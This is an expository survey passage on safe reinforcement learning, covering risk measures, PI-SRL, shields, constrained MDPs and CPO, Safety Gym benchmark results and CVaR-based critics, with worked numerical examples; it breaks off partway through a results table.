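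One way to avoid the difficulty of estimating a tail is to choose a risk measure that is easy to sample. At each step, the agent draws a small fixed number m of possible next states and records the largest of their future costs. The measure is the average of this maximum. Consider a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. With m = 2, at least one draw costs 10 with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the risk value is 3.6, compared with a mean of 2. An agent using this measure would therefore prefer a certain cost of 3 to the gamble. Two draws give an unbiased estimate of this risk value, whereas conditional value at risk (CVaR) calculated directly from a few samples is generally biased.

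Their main result limits regret, the total amount by which the risk values of the agent's policies exceed the best possible value over K runs. For runs of H steps and m of at least 2, the regret is at most

d^(3/2) × H × m^(H−1) × √K

apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that describe a state and action. The regret per run therefore shrinks as 1/√K, but the bound grows exponentially with the length of a run. With eight steps, the full formula is about 32 times larger for m = 2 than for risk-neutral learning, so the agent needs about 1,000 times as many runs for the same guarantee.

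The bounds for nested CVaR with a simulator grow only as a power of 1/(1 − γ). The difference probably reflects how the agent gets its data. With m = 2, the measure can almost double the weight of a rare bad step, so a rare sequence of seven such steps can get a weight of nearly 128 times its probability. A simulator lets the agent sample the states in that sequence directly, but an agent that learns from ordinary runs reaches them only by chance. Ruszczyński and Zhang state that exponential growth is unavoidable in general, although the lower bound they cite is for entropic risk.

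When the same method uses a small-sample version of CVaR, the factor m in the bound becomes the smaller of m and 1/α. At α = 0.05, the tail fraction therefore affects the bound only if the agent draws more than 20 next states at a time.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the risk of every transition is a weighted average of d unknown risk measures, with weights given by the features. This always holds if each state-action pair has its own feature, but then d is as large as the number of entries in the table the method was meant to avoid. The agent must also be able to sample several next states from the same situation, which it can usually do in a simulator but cannot do on a real machine.

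Ruszczyński and Zhang tested the method on a problem in which eight workers are assigned to eight jobs as the jobs arrive. They trained a version of the algorithm that requires less computation but is not covered by their theorem, using an equal mix of the mean and the two-draw measure, adapted to rewards. When the reward for each pairing was fixed, the risk-averse policy reduced the standard deviation of the total reward by 3.8% and the average by 0.7%. They attribute the small difference to the agent's limited control over risk in this problem.

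Their second test was to divide capital among five investments with unknown returns. Over four rounds, the risk-averse policy sometimes had both a higher average and a lower standard deviation. They suggest that caution compensated for features that described the value of each choice only approximately. Over eight rounds, the risk-averse policy had a 2.8% lower standard deviation but a 0.4% lower average.

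## The 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning and its helicopter example

The methods in the previous section learn about rare bad outcomes by experiencing them, which may destroy a real machine. A helicopter that learns to hover by trial and error may crash on its first flight and be too damaged to fly again.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) uses this helicopter as a recurring example. It defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter during learning or deployment. This definition covers both an agent that crashes a hundred times before flying perfectly and one that never crashes but learns little. It fits half of the survey's material badly, because many of the methods covered maximise something other than expected return.

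### Two places to intervene

The survey classifies methods into two groups by what the designer changes. The first group changes the criterion that defines the best policy. The second keeps the usual criterion and changes how the agent explores.

| Half | Branch | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Worst case | The agent maximises the lowest possible return, or the expected return under the worst plausible model |
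| Criterion | Risk-sensitive | The agent maximises an exponential utility, or the expected return minus a penalty for risk |
| Criterion | Constrained | The agent maximises expected return while keeping another quantity within a limit |
| Criterion | Other | The agent uses measures from finance, such as value-at-risk |
| Exploration | Initial knowledge | Learning starts from a teacher's examples instead of from nothing |
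| Exploration | Demonstrations | The agent learns a model from recorded demonstrations and finds a policy in it |
| Exploration | Teacher advice | A teacher supplies actions or information during learning |
| Exploration | Risk metric | The agent favours actions that it estimates to be less risky |

A 1994 example by Heger illustrates the worst-case branch. One policy earns 311 on average but may earn only 44, while the other always earns 310, not counting a later reward that both policies receive. The worst-case criterion selects the second policy, which lowers the average reward by 1 and raises the lowest possible reward by 266.

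In the risk-sensitive branch, the penalty can be the variance of the return or the probability of ending in an error state, such as a crash. The constrained branch includes a rare practical deployment, a tax collection system at the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance. The system's constraints represented legal requirements, business rules and limited resources.

### Why a cautious objective does not make learning safe

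Heger's learning algorithm for the worst-case criterion shows the difference between a safe final policy and safe learning. The algorithm raises its cost estimate for an action whenever it observes a worse result, and never lowers it.

Suppose the machine owner from the earlier examples uses this algorithm without knowing how often machines break down. The estimates for buying and skipping the service both start at 0. The first purchase raises the estimate for buying to 8, so the owner then skips the service. The estimate for skipping stays at 0 until a breakdown raises it to 50, after which the owner always buys the service. This final policy is as cautious as possible, but the owner reaches it only after a breakdown, which happens on average at the tenth skipped service. If that breakdown closes the business, the owner never uses the policy.

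An owner who minimises CVaR or entropic risk has the same problem, and may need several breakdowns to estimate how likely one is.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) provides evidence of this from simulations. It tests a method by Geibel and Wysotzki that must learn from experience how likely the agent is to reach an error state, and penalises that probability. In the helicopter task, the agent needed about 3,000 episodes to learn the probability, and crashes became much rarer only then. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, it needed about 6,000. In a business simulator, the agent went bankrupt too rarely to learn the probability at all.

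The problem exists only because the agent does not know what its actions will do. The planners in earlier sections know the transition probabilities, so a risk-averse objective can protect them even on the first run. A learner can also protect itself by starting with pessimistic estimates. An owner who initially assumes that skipping the service costs 50 always has the machine serviced and avoids breakdowns, but never learns whether the machine is reliable enough to go without service.

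García and Fernández argue that, in high-risk environments, an agent cannot completely avoid undesirable situations without external knowledge. For example, two helicopters might look identical, but one crashes if the pilot's first move is to the left and the other if it is to the right. No rule for the first move is safe for both unless the pilot has been told something about them.

Safe exploration does not produce a cautious final policy either. An owner who learns from the records of other people's machines has no breakdowns while learning. But if the owner wants to minimize the average cost, they will still choose plan B, which skips the service and has a breakdown in one run out of ten.

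### Four ways to change exploration

A good example of the branch that provides initial knowledge is the algorithm with which Martín and Lope won the helicopter event in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. It evolves a population of neural networks, each of which is a policy. The first population includes networks that copy teachers who fly without accidents, and the algorithm changes them only slightly from one generation to the next. This makes crashes less likely, but a slightly changed network can still crash. The competition scored only performance after learning.

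Abbeel and colleagues' work on helicopter aerobatics belongs to the demonstrations branch. A teacher flies the helicopter while a computer records the states and actions. The computer fits a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls, then uses reinforcement learning to find a good policy within that model. The policy controls the real helicopter only after this training. The learning itself is safe because it happens offline, but the demonstrations may not show what to do in states the teacher never visited.

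Teacher advice continues while the agent learns. In Clouse's "ask for help" method from 1997, the agent asks the teacher for an action when its highest and lowest estimates for the available actions are close together, which the method treats as a sign of uncertainty. This works badly in mazes, where the true values are close because a wrong step is easy to reverse. The agent can also fail to ask when it needs help. For example, suppose a machine owner has a 35% chance of skipping ten services without a breakdown. An owner who does so estimates the cost of skipping at 0 and the cost of a service at 8. Because these estimates are far apart, the owner does not ask for help, even though the estimate for skipping leaves out the cost of a breakdown.

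Alternatively, the teacher can decide when to step in. In a method by Vidal and colleagues, a person watching a robot presses a joystick button to punish it, then takes control and moves it to a suitable place to continue. García and Fernández object that people are inconsistent and may intervene in one situation but not in a very similar one. Constant supervision can also be too expensive.

For exploration guided by a risk metric, Gehring and Precup's 2013 algorithm measures how controllable each action is. After each step, the agent compares the result with its estimate and calls the difference δ. It then updates a score C for the action, with step size a:

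C ← C − a × (|δ| + C)

The score therefore moves towards the negative of the average size of the surprises. When exploring, the agent picks the action with the highest Q + wC, where Q is the estimated return and w is a weight.

For the machine owner, the long-run value of Q is −5 for skipping the service and −8 for buying it. Skipping gives a surprise of 5 in nine runs out of ten and of 45 in the tenth, an average of 9, so C settles at −9. Buying the service never causes surprises, so its C is 0. The owner prefers the service if w is above one third. But before the first breakdown, skipping has caused no surprises either, so the metric does not yet reflect the risk. According to the survey, this is the main drawback of the whole branch.

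### How PI-SRL explores

In 2012, García and Fernández introduced their own algorithm, Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL). PI-SRL belongs to the teacher-advice branch. It needs a baseline policy that performs the task safely but not well, such as a simple hand-written controller, and it relies on that policy in unfamiliar states.

The agent keeps a list of cases, each consisting of a state, an action and an estimate of the return from that state. A state counts as known if it is within a fixed radius of a stored state, and as unknown otherwise. The radius is the average distance between successive states when the baseline is in control.

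In the first stage, the agent learns to imitate the baseline.

1. In a known state, it takes the action stored in the nearest case.
2. In an unknown state, the baseline chooses the action, and the agent stores the state and action as a new case.
3. If the list grows too long, the agent deletes the cases it has used least.

In the helicopter task, an agent that stored all 600,000 state–action pairs from 100 baseline flights crashed continuously because small errors in imitation led it into states the baseline had never visited. PI-SRL avoids this problem because, during the first stage, the agent acts on its own and gets the baseline's advice in the states its errors lead to. The PI-SRL agent was limited to 49,735 cases and did not crash.

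In the second stage, the agent tries to improve on the baseline.

1. It estimates the return from each stored state by running its current policy.
2. In a known state, it takes the stored action plus random noise with standard deviation σ.
3. In an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the agent is back in a known one.
4. After the episode, the agent learns from it only if the total reward was close to the best so far, within a margin of 5%.
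5. If so, it replaces a stored action with the noisy version wherever that version did better than expected, and adds the unknown states as new cases.

Suppose that in a much simplified helicopter task, a stored case pairs being 1 metre too high with a thrust reduction of 0.20 and an estimated return of −50. At 1.2 metres too high, the helicopter is within the case's radius of 0.3, so the state is known. Noise changes the reduction to 0.23. The step has a reward of −1 and leads to a state with an estimated return of −45. Without discounting, the total is −46, which is better than −50, so 0.23 replaces 0.20 if the episode as a whole went well. If a gust lifts the helicopter to 1.6 metres too high, the nearest case is 0.6 away and the baseline takes control.

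The designer controls the risk through σ. García and Fernández suggest starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too high. On a real machine, this procedure could cause the damage it is meant to limit.

### Crashes, collisions and bankruptcies

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL in four simulated tasks. In the helicopter task, the state has 12 dimensions, the action has 4, and wind disturbs the flight. An episode lasts 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashes. The table shows the average reward per episode. For the learning algorithms, this average covers 5,000 episodes of learning in each of ten runs. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

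| Method | Average reward per episode | Crashes during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | −78,036 | Does not learn |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.0009 | −36,020 | 0 |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.009 | −15,140 | A low number |
| Evolved neural networks | −14,260 | Significantly more than PI-SRL |

Setting σ to 0.0009 cut the baseline's penalty by more than half without a crash in 50,000 episodes, which is a better result than García and Fernández suggest when they call the performance of the crash-free settings quite weak. Raising σ to 0.009 cut the baseline's penalty by 81% but led to some crashes. An operator with only one helicopter would probably choose the smaller value. The evolved networks crashed only early in learning, while PI-SRL crashed later, once its exploration had taken it further from the baseline.

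The results for parking a car are less reassuring. With σ at 0.0009, the car had no collisions but parked hardly better than the baseline. The highest reward came at σ = 0.09, where the reward per trial rose from 4.75 to 6.1, but the car averaged 78.8 collisions in 500 trials, or nearly one trial in six. Raising σ to 0.9 caused many more collisions and lowered the reward.

As the helicopter agent improves, it moves away from danger, because a helicopter hovers best near its target position, far from the speeds and angles that count as a crash. In the garage task, the shortest way in passes close to an obstacle, so the agent moves towards danger as it improves. Pole-balancing resembles the helicopter task. In the high-risk runs, there were 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the other 8,000, so the failure rate fell by more than half as the agent learned to keep the pole upright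 and the cart near the centre.

In the business simulator, an agent sets ten variables, such as the selling price and advertising budget, while competing with five other companies. The agent had no bankruptcies in 100 episodes at the three lowest settings, and few at the setting with the highest reward.

García and Fernández state that PI-SRL is completely safe if the agent runs only the first stage. Their parking experiment shows that this depends on conditions staying the same. When they tripled the random noise in the steering after the first stage, the car collided repeatedly even with σ at 0, because the noise pushed it out of the known states and the baseline could not always bring it back.

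The quality of the starting policy also matters. PI-SRL still learned to fly almost optimally when it started from a policy that occasionally crashed the helicopter, but it crashed more often while learning. When the starting policy crashed in nearly every episode, PI-SRL improved somewhat and then plateaued.

### When the teacher takes over too late

PI-SRL treats unfamiliar states as dangerous. This is a sensible guess, but an unfamiliar state may be harmless, and a familiar one may be next to an error state, where the agent still adds noise to its action. García and Fernández acknowledge that the agent will often enter error states while exploring if the boundary of the known states coincides with the boundary of the error states.

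With the sharp boundary, the baseline may also take over too late to prevent a crash. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019) therefore makes the probability of asking the teacher rise gradually with distance from the nearest stored state. A parameter k sets the steepness. With k = 6, in the version that worked best, the probability is about 12% at half the radius and 73% at the full radius. With k = 1, the agent asks half the time even in a state it has stored exactly.

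García and Fernández used the same σ that had produced crashes with PI-SRL. In ten runs of 5,000 episodes each, the new algorithm had no crashes with k at 1, 3 or 6, and with k = 6 it flew about as well as PI-SRL. At k = 12, where the rise is nearly as abrupt as PI-SRL's boundary, crashes occurred again. This is strong evidence that asking earlier helps, but they concede that their rules for choosing the parameters cannot guarantee failure-free exploration in every case.

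### Methods that offer a guarantee

A guarantee of safety requires a precise definition of safety. The paper *Safe Exploration* distinguishes three definitions. Under the first, a robot crawling through earthquake rubble must not get stuck. Under the second, a chemical plant must keep covering its expenses while it experiments. Under the third, a helicopter must stay within states that an expert has declared safe.

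*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) proposes a method based on the first definition. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that most exploration methods assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Most physical systems violate this assumption because they break. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restrict the agent to policies that preserve its ability to return, with a probability that the user sets.

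Suppose a rover can explore a crater but has only a 0.9 probability of climbing out again. If the user requires a 0.95 probability of return, the rover must stay out, however much it might learn inside. Finding the best exploration policy under this rule is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel give an efficient algorithm that considers only some of the safe policies, so it keeps the safety guarantee but may miss the best policy. In tests that included a simulated Martian landscape, the algorithm explored better than classical methods, which can get trapped.

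The agent needs a model of the transitions, or at least beliefs about them, to calculate its chance of returning. The ability to return is also an imperfect definition of safety. Under this definition, a rover that damages a camera and drives home has acted safely, and no rover can safely complete a mission that requires descending a one-way slope.

A second group of methods starts from a small region known to be safe and expands it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) assumes that a state is safe if some measurable feature is above a threshold. The agent decides where it may go with the help of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the feature in unvisited states and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The agent also needs a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the feature can change with distance.

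Suppose the threshold is 4, the feature is at least 10 where the rover stands, and it can change by at most 2 per metre. Every point within 3 metres is safe. The rover may visit such a point only if it can get there and back through safe states, so it cannot visit a safe ledge beyond a dangerous strip. The rover goes to the state it is most uncertain about among the safe states that could help expand the region, measures the feature there and updates the region. The safety guarantee holds with high probability, but only if the limit of 2 per metre is right. If the feature can change by 3 per metre, its value 3 metres away could be as low as 1.

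*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* builds on a technique that calculates a safe region, and a control policy for staying inside it, from the worst disturbances that could occur. The agent can take any action in the interior of the region, and the safe policy takes over at the edge. If a car is approaching a wall at 10 metres per second and can always brake at 5 metres per second squared or more, the edge is 10 metres from the wall. If a wet road could halve the braking, the edge moves to 20 metres, so an engineer who forgets about wet roads will calculate a safe region that is too large.

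*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield, a program that monitors the agent and blocks any individual action that would violate a safety rule. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, eventually or never happen. An algorithm then constructs the shield from the rule and a simplified model of the environment.

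The shield has to look ahead. If a tank holds 100 litres, fills at 2 litres a minute and has a valve that takes three minutes to close, the shield must start closing the valve at 94 litres, even if the agent chooses to keep it open. The shield needs no information about how the agent learns, so the same shield works whether the agent uses a simple table or a large neural network. In the published experiments, agents with shields performed at least as well as those without, and most learned better. Building a shield requires an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when.

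| Method | What it needs beforehand | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| PI-SRL | A safe baseline policy, and a task in which nearby states call for similar actions | Fewer failures in tests, with no guarantee |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A model of the transitions or beliefs about them, and a required probability of return | The ability to return with that probability |
| Gaussian process with a Lipschitz constant | A safe starting region, a measurable safety feature and a limit on how quickly it changes | Safe states only, with high probability |
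| Reachability | A model of the system and its worst disturbances | A region that the safe controller can always stay inside |
| Shield | A formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment | No violations, if the model covers everything relevant to the rule |

The requirements in the middle column are hard to meet in an unfamiliar environment, where exploration is most useful. Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues (2018) try to reduce them in *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, using an approach that needs neither a safety function for the whole environment nor a specific form of model. PI-SRL's requirement is often the easiest to meet in industry, where a conservative controller may already be running the machine. A safety rule is easier to supply when experts know exactly what must not happen but have no controller that performs the task.

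### How well the division holds

Under the survey's division, methods based on CVaR and methods based on teacher advice can both be called "safe" learning, though they protect against different things. García and Fernández observe that most methods that change the criterion aim for a safe final policy, not safe exploration. That may be enough for a designer who trains only in a simulator, but one who trains on a real helicopter also needs exploration to be safe.

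The boundary between the criterion half and the exploration half is less clear. García and Fernández admit that the exploration half strictly includes the criterion half, because an agent with a different criterion also explores differently. They add that turning Gehring and Precup's controllability score into a constraint would move the method from the exploration half to the criterion half. Moldovan and Abbeel's method is in the criterion half because it uses a constraint, although its whole purpose is safe exploration. A shield could go in either half, since it enforces a constraint by overruling the agent's actions, much as a teacher would.

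The constrained branch causes the most confusion. García and Fernández call it a natural solution to the problem of safe exploration, but they also object that constrained methods do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. The first statement is true of methods that restrict each step of learning, such as a rule that the agent must always be able to return, and the second is true of methods that only limit the variance or CVaR of the final policy.

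Changing exploration does not always reduce harm, either. Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, for example, deliberately makes dangerous situations more common during training. It would be clearer to ask separately how each method evaluates the final policy and what it allows the agent to do while learning. García and Fernández come close to this when they consider combining the two halves. For instance, an agent could at first ask a teacher for help in unknown states, then rely on a learned probability of failure once it has enough data.

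Some of the survey's criticisms of risk measures are too sweeping. García and Fernández reject variance and the worst case as general criteria because of a grid world in which reaching a goal earns 1 and entering an error state earns 0 and ends the episode. All policies in this grid world have the same worst case, and a policy that heads for the error states need not have a higher variance. Without discounting, a policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and one that reaches it with probability 0.9 both have a variance of 0.09. But their mean returns are 0.1 and 0.9, so an agent that maximises the mean minus a multiple of the variance still chooses the second policy. The example mainly shows that the designer should have penalised the error states. The survey also treats exponential utility as a penalty on variance, which is accurate only when the aversion to risk is small.

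The survey's treatment of CVaR is dated. García and Fernández mention one learning algorithm for it, under "other" criteria, and note that the algorithm had proved effective only in a problem with 14 states.

Later surveys give much more space to constraints, which were one of the four criteria in the 2015 survey and have since become the standard way to state the problem. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu and colleagues, 2022) organises the field around five questions: how to find a safe policy, how much data this takes, where people apply the methods, which benchmarks allow fair comparisons, and what problems remain. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) starts from the constrained MDP and extends it to several agents learning together.

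Methods are easier to compare when researchers all limit the expected value of a stated cost, because they can run their algorithms on the same tasks. García and Fernández had found so many definitions of risk that they thought a common test would be difficult to design.

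## Safety Gym and limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) has a reward for doing the task and a separate cost for causing harm. The standard reference is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The model adds cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ to an ordinary MDP, each with its own limit d₁, …, dₘ. A policy π has an expected return J(π) and, for each cost function, an expected total cost

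Jᵢ(π) = E[C₍ᵢ,₀₎ + γC₍ᵢ,₁₎ + γ²C₍ᵢ,₂₎ + …]

where C₍ᵢ,ₜ₎ is the i-th cost at step t. The agent looks for the policy with the highest J(π) among those with Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i.

Because the limits apply to averages, the agent does not need to track the cost so far. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, note that under mild conditions some optimal policy depends only on the current state. If the model is known and finite, linear programming can find an optimal policy, which may have to choose actions at random. Suppose the machine owner wants to spend as little as possible on servicing while keeping expected breakdowns to at most 0.05 per run. Skipping every service gives 0.1 expected breakdowns, so the owner should skip half of them, chosen at random.

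In 2019, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements. The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but a designer cannot tell in advance how much harm a given penalty will allow. Achiam and colleagues had shown how sensitive results can be to the penalty's weight. When a simulated four-legged robot had to run in a circle, a weight of 1 led to massive costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never earned any reward. With a constraint, the designer states the requirement directly as a limit on cost, and can reuse the cost function for new tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

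Ray and colleagues also reject risk measures applied to the return, because these mix task performance with safety. This objection does not apply to Chow and colleagues' method, which applies CVaR to a separate cost. A more serious difficulty is that someone has to write the cost function and can leave out a danger. Ray and colleagues reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs.

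### Constrained policy optimization

The Lagrangian method described earlier raises the penalty for violations only after they occur. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, aims to keep every policy during training close to the limit. Each update has four steps.

1. The agent runs its current policy and estimates the cost advantage of each action, which is how much more the action costs in the long run than the policy's average action in the same state. It does the same for rewards.
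2. It predicts the expected cost of a new policy by adding the average advantage of the new policy's actions, divided by 1 − γ, to the current expected cost. The prediction uses the states that the current policy visits, so it is reliable only for similar policies.
3. It therefore considers only policies in a trust region, where the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy is at most δ.
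4. It approximates the return and the cost by linear functions of the change in the policy's parameters, solves the resulting small problem, and shortens the step if the sampled data suggest that the new policy would break the limit.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, x for speed and y for steering, and the trust region allows a change of length up to 1. Raising x by 1 adds 4 to the return and 10 to the cost. Raising y by 1 adds 3 to the return and nothing to the cost. The expected cost is now 22, and the limit is 25. Without the cost limit, the best step would raise x by 0.8 and y by 0.6, which would add 5 to the return but bring the cost to 30. With the limit, x can rise by only 0.3, so the best step raises y by 0.95 and adds 4.1 to the return.

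If an earlier error has left the cost at 32, the agent can still reach 25 in one step by lowering x by 0.7. If the cost is 40, the agent cannot reach 25 in one step, because the largest possible reduction is 10. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the return and lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows, in this case to 30.

CPO also computes a new Lagrange multiplier at every update, so the multiplier does not have to build up over time. In the step from 22 to 25, the implied trade-off is about 0.31 units of return per unit of cost.

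Achiam and colleagues prove that, if an update solves the problem in the first three steps exactly, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. This guarantee is weak at ordinary settings. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the cost may exceed the limit by 1,400. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. Keeping the excess below 1 would require a δ of about 5 billionths. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that an update with a full guarantee would take steps too small to be practical.

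CPO did better in experiments than the bound suggests, keeping the cost close to the limit for a simple point robot, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The Lagrangian method often overcorrected or undercorrected. The ant trained with it stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update, and then the cost rose faster than the multiplier could.

### Safety Gym's robots and hazards

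In 2019, OpenAI announced the Safety Gym benchmark and called for algorithms that are "safe even while learning". The benchmark, which Ray and colleagues describe, has three simulated robots. Point can turn and move on a flat surface, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. A robot must reach a series of goals, press a series of highlighted buttons, or push a box to a series of goals.

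The things to avoid include dangerous circles on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons. Each combination of robot and task has one version with some of these and another with many more, making 18 environments. The layout changes at random before every run, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route.

By default, each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues limit the expected total cost of a run to 25, so up to 2.5% of steps may be unsafe on average. They measure the average return, the average cost per run, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training.

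The table gives the results at the end of training, averaged over the 18 environments. Each figure is relative to PPO. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore the cost. "Excess cost" is how far the average cost exceeds 25.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
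| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods almost eliminated the excess cost but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO kept more of the return, but only by far exceeding the limit. This reversed the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the 2017 version's extra cost for the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. Achiam and colleagues had found that this extra cost almost made up for CPO's errors, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to CPO.

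Doggo was much harder to train than the other robots. It learned to walk with PPO, but the two algorithms that used a Lagrange multiplier achieved 0% and 5% of PPO's return.

### Results on the successors

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the successor to Safety Gym that researchers now commonly use. It has similar navigation tasks, as well as locomotion tasks in which each step where the robot exceeds a speed limit has a cost of 1. Other benchmarks include *GUARD* (2023), which builds on Safety Gym, and *CRAX* (2026), which is designed for speed.

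Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. They ran each final policy 100 times and also calculated the CVaR at α = 0.1, the average cost of the ten worst runs. The table shows the results for Point on the easier goal task. SAC reuses stored experience, and FOCOPS is a simplified relative of CPO.

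| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Despite the paper's title, four of the five algorithms exceeded the limit on mean cost. CPO met the limit but hardly performed the task, and its worst runs had an average cost of 139. These figures do not directly contradict those from 2019, because Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million steps, while Ray and colleagues trained the Point robot for ten million. On two harder tasks, the CVaR ranged from 246 to 455.

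### What an average of 25 allows

Suppose one policy incurs a cost of exactly 25 in every run, and another incurs a cost of 250 in a tenth of runs and zero in the rest. Both have a mean cost of 25, so both meet the limit, and a Lagrangian method treats them identically. Their CVaRs at α = 0.1 are 25 and 250. A robot following the second policy spends a quarter of its time doing something unsafe in its bad runs.

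Costs are never negative, so the average over the worst tenth of runs is at most ten times the overall mean. Any policy that meets the limit therefore has a CVaR of at most 250. A designer can use existing methods to guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 by lowering the limit on the mean to 2.5, as long as the final policy meets it. However, the lower limit also excludes the steady policy, whose tail is acceptable.

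Tetteh and Fleming tried a milder version on two locomotion tasks, with limits of 10 and 5 and one training run per setting. With a Lagrange multiplier, SAC had a CVaR of 0 on both tasks, while PPO's CVaR was below 25 on only one.

An expected-cost limit can also allow frequent but small violations. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent has two opportunities to move, each with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the limit is 1.95. If the agent moves with probability 0.9 each time, its expected cost is 1.8, but in 81% of runs it moves twice and its cost of 2 exceeds the limit by 0.05.

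How much this matters depends on the harm. If each unsafe step leaves a scratch on a warehouse floor and a company runs thousands of robots, the company cares about the total number of scratches, so the mean is the right measure. But if 25 steps in a hot area do no damage and 250 destroy the robot, the erratic policy destroys one robot in ten, while the steady policy destroys none.

### Critics that estimate the tail

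Yang and colleagues changed the critic that predicts future cost. Their method, WCSAC, builds on SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. Its critic estimates both the mean Q and the variance V of the cost still to come, and assumes that this cost has a normal distribution. The CVaR is then

Q + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α) × √V

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.1, this is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. The multiplier rises when this estimate exceeds the limit, and the policy learns to avoid actions with a high estimated CVaR.

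For the steady policy, the formula gives 25, which is correct. The erratic policy has a standard deviation of 75, so the formula gives 25 + 1.755 × 75, or about 157, but the true CVaR is 250. In a later journal version, Yang, Simão and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may underestimate the cost. They add a variant that learns the quantiles of the cost, like the distributional critics described earlier, and find that it behaves more conservatively.

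A better estimate of the distribution may still be wrong early in training. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) argues that WCSAC adjusts its multiplier using the critic's estimate, so a critic that underestimates the tail keeps the penalty too low. Its method instead adjusts the multiplier using the CVaR of the costs of completed runs.

A separate problem is that WCSAC limits the CVaR of the cost still to come from each state, regardless of the cost so far. An agent that has already incurred a cost of 200 may continue with a policy whose remaining cost has a CVaR of 25. The limit therefore does not bound the CVaR of the total cost at every point in a run.

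*TRC* (2023) extends CPO's trust-region approach to CVaR. According to a review in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), TRC has almost no violations but uses data inefficiently because it needs new samples for each update.

Lee and colleagues measure CVaR over single steps, which adds little in the navigation tasks. When each step costs 0 or 1, the CVaR is the share of unsafe steps divided by α, up to a maximum of 1, so limiting it is equivalent to limiting the mean. Per-step CVaR is more informative for speed, which can exceed a threshold by a little or a lot.

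### Whether the worst runs improve

Tetteh and Fleming compared WCSAC with their own method, OQ-SAC, which has a quantile critic and explores actions whose value is uncertain. Each cell gives the return, then the CVaR of the total cost at α = 0.1.

| Locomotion task | SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | WCSAC | OQ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3255; 597 | 2756; 0 | 2868; 0 |
| Hopper | 1164; 97 | 1016; 179.8 | 877; 1.0 |
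| Ant | 2909; 6.1 | −683; 4.5 | 2656; 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 1273; 6.8 | 481; 34.3 | 1617; 10.7 |

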